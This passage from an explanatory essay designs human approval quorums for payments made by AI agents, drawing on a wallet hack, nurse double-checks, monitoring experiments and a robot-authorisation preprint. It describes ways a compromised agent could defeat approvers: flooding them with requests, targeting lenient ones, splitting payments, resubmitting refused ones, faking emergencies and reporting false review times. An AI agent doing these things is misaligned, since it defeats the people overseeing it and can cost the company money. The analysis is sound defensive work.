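Using separate software could have helped even if nobody noticed anything wrong. Safe's altered page substituted the false transaction, so a signer using a clean program would have signed the genuine transfer. That signature would not have counted towards the false transaction, and the attackers would have needed another of the six signers to use the altered page.

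Rivas and colleagues also suggest automatically checking each transaction against the company's own rules, such as a rule that this wallet may make only plain transfers. Safe lets anyone submit the signatures to the blockchain, and the attackers did this themselves. The company would therefore have to run the check before the devices sign, or build it into the account.

### Two nurses and one dose

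Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?"

The evidence that double-checking prevents errors is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, covers 13 studies, of which only three were good quality. One of the three followed 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked.

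Another was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted a wrong dose. In the double-check group, 67% missed it, compared with 91% in the single-check group. The difference could be due to chance, and the groups handled different drugs. The third good study measured only how often nurses followed the procedure.

A much larger trial from 1992, which the reviewers rated fair, covered 129,234 doses on three wards. Nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it. The reduction is useful if real, but staff had to report some kinds of error themselves, so many probably went unrecorded.

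Few of the studies looked at whether the checks were independent. Westbrook and colleagues did so in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), for which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and this is what the nurses did:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
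| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The required double-checks had no clear effect on errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower, but the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Since only 36 checks were independent, the study provides almost no evidence about how well independent checks work. It does show that a hospital can involve two people nearly every time but hardly ever get two separate judgements.

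Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses for which the hospital didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the others that didn't require a check. Perhaps people check better when they have decided a check is worthwhile, or perhaps careful nurses are more likely to ask for one.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, reports some of the nurses' reasons for primed checks. They were short of time and colleagues, and they were familiar with many of the medicines. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and saw no point in repeating the whole process.

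A controller who approves the same supplier every month could reason in the same way, and would be vulnerable when the account number changes. The company's task is otherwise easier, because its officers handle a few large payments instead of thousands of doses and can review them on separate devices without talking to each other. But nurses mostly guard against accidents, while the officers may face an attacker who has designed the payment to look familiar.

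### When two people watch one machine

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments on social loafing in people who cross-checked an automated system while doing other work. Some worked alone, and others had a partner. Of those with partners, some expected the experimenters to judge only the team, while the rest expected feedback on their own performance.

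People who shared the task without individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, these teams did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback performed about as well as those working alone, so their teams found more failures than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes an earlier experiment with a similar pattern.

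This resembles an approval quorum in some ways, since the officers also check a machine's output and have other work to do. Each officer signs by name, but that puts them in the better-performing group only if they expect someone to look at how well they checked. If the company reviews approvals only when money goes missing, an officer may reasonably expect no feedback for years.

Participants in these laboratory tasks also had little at stake. Officers might try harder when millions of dollars are at risk, or they might become careless after a hundred harmless requests. Kodathala and colleagues' experiments on agent approvals don't test either possibility, because no people took part.

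### Should approvers see each other's decisions?

Schrock suggests showing earlier decisions to later approvers so that each approval is better informed. The suggestion also responds to an attack in which a dishonest orchestrator describes the payment differently to the treasurer and the controller. Both signatures would be valid, and the officers might not discover the difference if they never compared what they were told.

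The danger is that an approver will defer to a senior colleague. In the simulation in Koyama and colleagues' review, junior nurses failed to correct a senior colleague's error. Similarly, a controller who sees that the chief financial officer has already approved an action may find it awkward to refuse.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared second checks made with the first inspector's results hidden and visible. Participants searched mammogram-like images for a rare letter E among Fs. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors.

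In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked. People who worked alone found 40% of the targets and teams found 71%. Team members searched as long and as thoroughly as people working alone. Counted separately, first inspectors found 50% of the targets and second inspectors 46%. If their misses had been independent, the teams would have found about 73%, so there was little sign of shared error. Teams also raised more false alarms, with three per team over 320 images compared with 1.6 for someone working alone.

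In the second experiment, second inspectors saw the first inspector's marks and spent significantly less time searching. They still found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and the teams did better than people working alone.

Cymek also reviews earlier work suggesting that visibility does the most harm when the first checker is highly reliable. In a simulated chemical plant, second checkers made much less effort when they could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, but not when the ratings were hidden. In a study of document checking, second readers missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. If this applies to payments, the controller will check least carefully after the officer with the best reputation, so an attacker would gain most by deceiving that officer.

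These experiments used honest images. Hiding votes would not have saved Bybit, whose signers all received the same false information.

The company can get most of what Schrock wants without showing approvals. It can give both officers the same details of the action, and the payment system can compare their signed contexts and flag differences, as Schrock also recommends. It can tell everyone immediately about a refusal and the reason, since unnecessary caution only delays the payment. It can hide approvals until each officer has recorded a provisional decision, then let them discuss the payment before they sign.

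This works best if the company asks all the officers at once. Under Schrock's signed chain, the chief financial officer can't sign until the controller has, so the chief financial officer knows the controller has approved when the request arrives. A company that needs proof of the order of signatures has to give up some independence.

### Making approvals more independent

Separate reporting lines address pressure from a common manager. The company could replace the treasurer or the controller on the roster with someone from internal audit who reports to the board. The chief financial officer could then no longer get two approvals by instructing two subordinates. However, an auditor may know less about suppliers and may rely on the finance officer's opinion. Separate reporting lines also don't help when the approval screen shows false information.

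Approvers are harder to deceive when they obtain their information separately. The treasurer could compare the payment with the original contract while the controller calls the supplier on a number from an old invoice. The agent must not supply the contract or the number, because it could supply false ones. If both officers used the same supplier database, someone who altered it could deceive them both. These checks take work, so they suit a payment to a new account better than a monthly rent payment.

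Review-time records can reveal an officer who approves without reading. Schrock recommends recording when each approver received the request, first opened it and approved it, and allows the company to discount an approval that came too quickly. Approving a complicated transfer two seconds after opening it is good evidence of rubber-stamping, but approving it after five minutes is only weak evidence of care, because the officer may have spent that time on something else. The orchestrator supplies these times, so it could also report false ones that make an approval look careful.

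Test requests measure attention more directly. Airports insert fake threat images into baggage scans to counter what Cymek calls the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things that rarely appear. The company could occasionally send its officers a fake payment request that its systems can't execute, then tell each one whether they caught it. This would give them the individual feedback that restored the team advantage in the monitoring experiments.

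With enough tests, the company could even estimate c. If each officer wrongly approves a share p of the tests and both wrongly approve a share q, then

c = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

If two officers each fail 10 of 100 tests, and three of those failures are on the same tests, c is about 0.22. If the officers were independent, we would expect one shared failure, and the two extra could easily be chance. Three officers who see only a few large payments a year would also notice 100 fake ones. For the invented company, the tests would be more useful for keeping the officers alert than for measuring c.

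Limits on the number of requests protect the officers' attention. A compromised agent could send requests until somebody approves one out of fatigue. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, flooding succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a modelled human approver, even with a gateway that limited requests. With a strict limit, the agent could also delay the payroll by using up the allowance with nonsense requests.

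The company could instead send fewer kinds of action to the quorum. Double-checks at the children's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes. At that rate, 50 requests a day would take more than five hours, and the officers would soon start to skim. If the company reserves the quorum for payments above a minimum amount, it has to add up related payments. Otherwise an agent could avoid a $1 million minimum by splitting the $2.4 million transfer into three payments of $800,000.

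## How many approvers should be required, and from how many?

An approval rule can fail by letting the $2.4 million transfer through when the account number is false, or by holding up a genuine payment because too few officers can respond. Raising k stops more bad payments but delays more good ones. Adding people to the roster without changing k has the opposite effect.

### The two failures in numbers

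Let p be the probability that one approver wrongly approves a bad request. If all n people on the roster answer and their errors are independent, the probability that at least k of them approve it is

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Under a 2-of-3 rule with p = 0.1, exactly two officers err with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three err with probability 0.001, which makes 0.028 in total.

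Now let a be the probability that an approver can respond in time. The rule blocks a needed action if fewer than k people can respond, and the probability of this is

Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to j = k − 1.

The last column of this table gives the opposite, the chance that enough people can respond:

| Rule | Chance of approving a bad action (p = 0.1) | Chance that enough approvers can respond (a = 0.9) |
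|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.010 | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 97.2% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.081 | 99.95% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.001 | 72.9% |
| 3-of-4 | 0.0037 | 94.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0086 | 99.1% |

The 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-2 and 2-of-3 in both columns, but the company has to find five suitable people and take up more of their time.

The figures are too optimistic if people fail together. Errors that approvers share set a minimum error rate that no choice of k and n can reduce. Approvers can also be unavailable at the same time, for example if all the finance officers attend the same conference or a broken login system locks everyone out.

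### Looking for the most lenient approvers

With k fixed at two approvals, increasing the roster from three people to five nearly triples the chance of a wrongful approval, from 0.028 to 0.081, because whoever wants the payment approved has more people to try.

Some approvers are also more lenient than others. Suppose three of the five wrongly approve 2% of bad requests and the other two wrongly approve 30%. Two approvers picked at random would let through 1.3% of bad requests on average, but the two lenient ones would let through 9%. An agent with access to past approvals could work out who the lenient approvers are, so neither the agent nor the employee who instructs it should choose the approvers.

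The company can prevent this with a fixed panel. For each request, the payment system picks two people from the roster at random, and both must approve. If everyone has the same p, the risk is then p², or 0.01, however long the roster is. The system may replace a panel member who is away, but not one who refuses. Some people with doubts will not answer, so the system should replace only those who marked themselves as away before the request arrived.

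If everyone answers and a single refusal vetoes the request, a bad request succeeds only if all n people approve it. The probability of that is 0.001 for three people and 0.00001 for five, so a longer roster makes wrongful approval less likely. But a longer roster also blocks more good requests, because needless refusals are final too. If each officer needlessly refuses 5% of good payments, a roster of three will block 14% of them and a roster of five will block 23%.

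A requester can also ask again after a refusal. Schrock doesn't let a denied authorization become an approval, but an agent that changes the amount by one cent gets a new action hash and can start a new request. If each attempt had an independent 0.028 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 25%. The payment system should therefore link requests that concern the same invoice or payee, and show approvers any earlier refusal.

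### An election with no spare key

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to cancel an election because its rule required all three trustees to take part in decrypting the result. The IACR (2025) was filling three director and four officer positions using Helios, a system that keeps votes encrypted until the trustees decrypt the result. Each trustee held part of the key, and all three parts were required so that no two trustees could collude to determine the result or read individual votes. One trustee irretrievably lost his part, so nobody could obtain the result. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the opening of the association's statement.

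Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* quotes more of the statement and reports that voting ran from 17 October to 16 November. The association scheduled a new election for 21 November to 20 December, adopted a 2-of-3 threshold, and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. The trustee who had lost his key resigned, and NDTV reported that Michel Abdalla was replacing him.

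heise online's *WTF* describes the new threshold as a slight weakening of security. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, also reported the change, and one of his readers asked whether any two trustees could now collude. They could, and preventing this was the reason for the original rule.

A k-of-n rule withstands k − 1 colluders and n − k lost keys. To withstand c colluders and l lost keys, an organisation therefore needs

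k = c + 1 and n = c + l + 1.

The IACR wanted protection from two colluders and now also needed to survive one lost key, which gives a 3-of-4 rule. Another of Schneier's readers proposed 3-of-5, which would tolerate two lost keys. Under the bylaws, the three members of the election committee served as the trustees, so either rule would have required more trustees.

A lost key does less damage to a payment quorum than it did to the IACR election, because the company can enrol a new key for the controller and ask for approval again. The IACR couldn't do this because voters had already encrypted their votes, and decrypting them required the lost key. Similarly, if the company split its directory root key into three shares and required all of them, it could never sign another directory entry with that key after losing one share.

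### How long approval takes

Most blocked requests will only be delayed. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a September preprint, describes software that checks each action of a robot controlled by a language model against a mission that an operator has signed. It suggests that the main delay may come from waiting for supervisors to respond, rather than from cryptography. With separate signatures, each additional approver adds one signature check, which takes an ordinary computer less than a millisecond, but the approver may be asleep when the request arrives.

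Chepuri and Srivastava give no measured response times, and Safe's "minutes or hours" isn't a measurement either. A simple model at least shows how k and n affect the wait. Suppose the company asks everyone at once, each officer takes T on average to answer, and an officer who hasn't answered yet is equally likely to do so in any given minute. The average wait for the k-th answer is

T × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

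If T is one hour, the average wait is 90 minutes for 2-of-2, 50 minutes for 2-of-3 and 47 minutes for 3-of-5. A larger roster saves time because the payment doesn't have to wait for the slowest people. If the second of two officers gets the request only after the first has signed, the average wait is two hours.

Under a 2-of-3 rule in the same model, a second officer signs within 15 minutes of the first only 39% of the time. A company that used Schrock's default window would often have to collect the first signature again. It could ask the officers to review the payment separately and then sign at an agreed time, instead of lengthening the window.

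Advance approval also saves time. Chepuri and Srivastava would let a supervisor approve a class of low-risk actions in advance for one mission. For high-risk actions, they would tie each approval to the exact robot, mission version, scope and expiry time, because a broad, reusable approval would defeat the purpose of asking.

### Substitutes and emergencies

Suppose a payment has to go out tonight to keep a factory's electricity on, but the treasurer is on a plane and the controller is in hospital. The company could have named a deputy for each of its three officers in advance. If all six people can approve at any time, the rule becomes 2-of-6 and the chance of a wrongful approval rises from 0.028 to 0.114.

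If each officer has a different deputy, who can approve only when that officer is away, just three people are eligible at any moment and the risk stays at 0.028. When officers and deputies are each available 90% of the time, at least one of each pair is available 99% of the time, and the company can meet the 2-of-3 rule 99.97% of the time.

Officers can declare themselves away before a holiday, but someone else has to do it after an accident. In that case, activating a deputy should require as many people as changing the roster, since the effect is the same. Under Schrock's scheme, bringing in a deputy who isn't on the roster also changes the policy, so the company would have to collect any earlier approvals again.

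An emergency override lets one person act immediately and explain later. Schrock's quorum draft doesn't provide for one, so the company would have to write its own rule. If the override works for any payment, the effective quorum is one. A review the next morning may identify a thief but might not recover the money. The company could limit overrides to payments below $50,000 to suppliers it has already paid and whose account details haven't changed recently.

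Even honest employees may come to prefer the override if a quorum takes an hour and an override takes a minute, and they will soon treat more payments as urgent. With p = 0.1, sending one payment in five through the override would raise the average chance of a wrongful approval from 0.028 to 0.042. An attacker would always choose the override and face only one approver. The company should therefore alert every officer to each use, have someone else review it within a day, and count how often people use the override. Frequent use probably means that the ordinary rule needs more approvers or a longer deadline.

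The agent must not decide what counts as an emergency, because an attacker can mark a forged invoice as urgent. Chepuri and Srivastava tested false emergencies among other attacks. In an early trial, their policy allowed a robot to return to base but omitted the intended condition that a trusted source had reported a low battery, so the software accepted the return. After the researchers added the condition, the software rejected the same action.

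Every request also needs a deadline, after which the payment system treats it as refused. Otherwise an old request could stay open until a careless approver accepts it. The deadline should depend on when the payment is due and who is on duty. An officer who answers 90% of requests within four hours might answer only half within 15 minutes. With three such officers, a 2-of-3 rule would succeed 97.2% of the time with a four-hour deadline but only 50% of the time with a 15-minute one.

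### Stopping an agent

Suppose the agent is paying a batch of 300 approved invoices when the controller notices that several account numbers are wrong. If stopping the agent required two people, it would keep paying while the controller looked for a colleague. The company can let any one of the three officers stop the agent and still require two to start it, because a mistaken stop usually only wastes some time, while a mistaken start can lose the money. If each officer is independently available 90% of the time, at least one can respond 99.9% of the time.

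Restarting the agent should take two approvals again. Otherwise one officer could overrule the colleague who stopped it.

For robots, Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for human help. These actions would need no approval at the time, but each would be allowed only under narrow conditions. Their software blocks ordinary actions when it can't complete its checks, so the robot needs safe actions that remain available during a failure.

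Stopping an agent can cause harm. A hospital robot that stops in a corridor may leave a patient waiting for medicine, and an attacker could keep it there with repeated false warnings. A thief with one officer's key could stop the company's payments every morning. The company could make each stop expire after 24 hours unless a second officer extends it, and replace an officer's key if the officer denies ordering a stop made with it. A stop should also let the current payment finish and block new ones, so that no payment is left half done.

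### Which actions need a quorum?

Chepuri and Srivastava base the number of approvals on a risk score ρ, which depends on such things as the action, the place, the force involved and the effect on privacy:

| Risk score | Approvals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below τ₁ | 1 | Moving along a public corridor |
| From τ₁ to just below τ₂ | 2 | Entering a restricted area |
| τ₂ or above | t of n | Disabling a safety device |

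The language model can't lower the score by describing an action differently, because separate software assigns the action's type. But under the preprint's scheme, each organisation sets the score, both cut-offs and t. In the preprint's live tests, the software rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that two models produced. Those tests checked whether actions stayed within the signed mission, so they don't show how many approvers an action should have.

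Costs give a rough way to choose. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the whole amount is lost if it goes through, and everyone on the roster reviews every payment at a cost of $50 each. A payment that lacks enough available approvers costs the company $5,000 if it is large and $20 if it is small. With the probabilities from the first table, the average cost per payment is:

| Rule | $2.4 million payment | $2,000 payment |
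|---|---|---|
| No approval | $2,400 | $2 |
| 1-of-1 | $790 | $52 |
| 2-of-3 | $357 | $151 |
| 3-of-5 | $313 | $250 |

For the large payment, either quorum is far cheaper than a single approver. The difference between the two quorums is too small to matter, since all the inputs are guesses. Reviewing the small payment costs much more than the fraud it could prevent. The calculation works less well for harms that are hard to price, such as deleting the only copy of customers' records. Such irreversible actions probably warrant a quorum even when the estimated loss is modest.

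### Splitting one action into several

Schrock's quorum check evaluates each action separately, so it can't detect when an agent splits a large payment to stay below the amount that requires a quorum. Another part of the payment system has to keep a running total and determine whether the next payment needs a quorum.

Suppose payments of $1 million or more need a quorum, and the agent pays one supplier $800,000 on 31 January and $800,000 on 1 February. Adding up payments by calendar month wouldn't trigger the quorum, but adding up the past 30 days would, because the total is $1.6 million. An attacker could get around this by inventing three suppliers and paying each of them $800,000, or by using three agents. The company therefore also needs to limit the total of all payments made without a quorum, whichever agent made them and whoever received them. A limit of $3 million in any 30 days would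 mean the company could lose at most $3 million from such payments in that period.

As with used approvals, the payment system must check and update the totals in one indivisible step. The totals should also include payments that are waiting to go out.

Some harmful sequences don't involve large amounts. An agent could change a supplier's account number one week and make a routine payment the next. A spending total wouldn't catch this, so changing the account number should need its own quorum. For actions without a price, such as exporting customer records, the company can count the actions or the records. Chepuri and Srivastava's design similarly allows a step counter for missions that permit only a fixed number of actions.

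### Choosing k and n

It is tempting to start with the keys that already exist, but a company with three officers and seven enrolled devices still has only three possible approvers. It can choose a rule in this order:

1. Describe the action and the worst result of approving it wrongly, blocking it or delaying it. If a single approver or an automatic limit is enough, don't use a quorum.
2. List the people who understand the action and could refuse it without fear. Leave out the initiator and anyone who can change other approvers' accounts.
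3. Decide how many of these people could be dishonest, deceived or under threat at once. Call this number c and set k to at least c + 1. If agents also hold keys that count, raise k by the number of those keys.
4. Decide how many people could be absent or without a key at once. Call this number l and set n to at least k + l. If the list is too short, train more people or accept more delay, but don't give anyone a second place.
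5. Estimate p from test requests and a from real response times, and put them into the two formulas. Then repeat the calculation with some shared errors and absences.
6. Decide who chooses the approvers, what a refusal does, who may act as a substitute, and how many people it takes to stop the action or use an override. Work out the effective quorum size again with each of these routes included.
7. Enrol one approver identifier for each person, and only then register their keys.
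8. Rehearse with one officer unavailable and one key missing. Check the response times and the number of overrides after a few months, and change the rule if people are avoiding it.

For the transfer, the company might want protection from one dishonest officer and one absence, which requires 2-of-3 approval. To also withstand two officers working together, it would need 3-of-4. The fourth approver could be the head of internal audit, but a spare token held by the treasurer would not count because it does not add a person.
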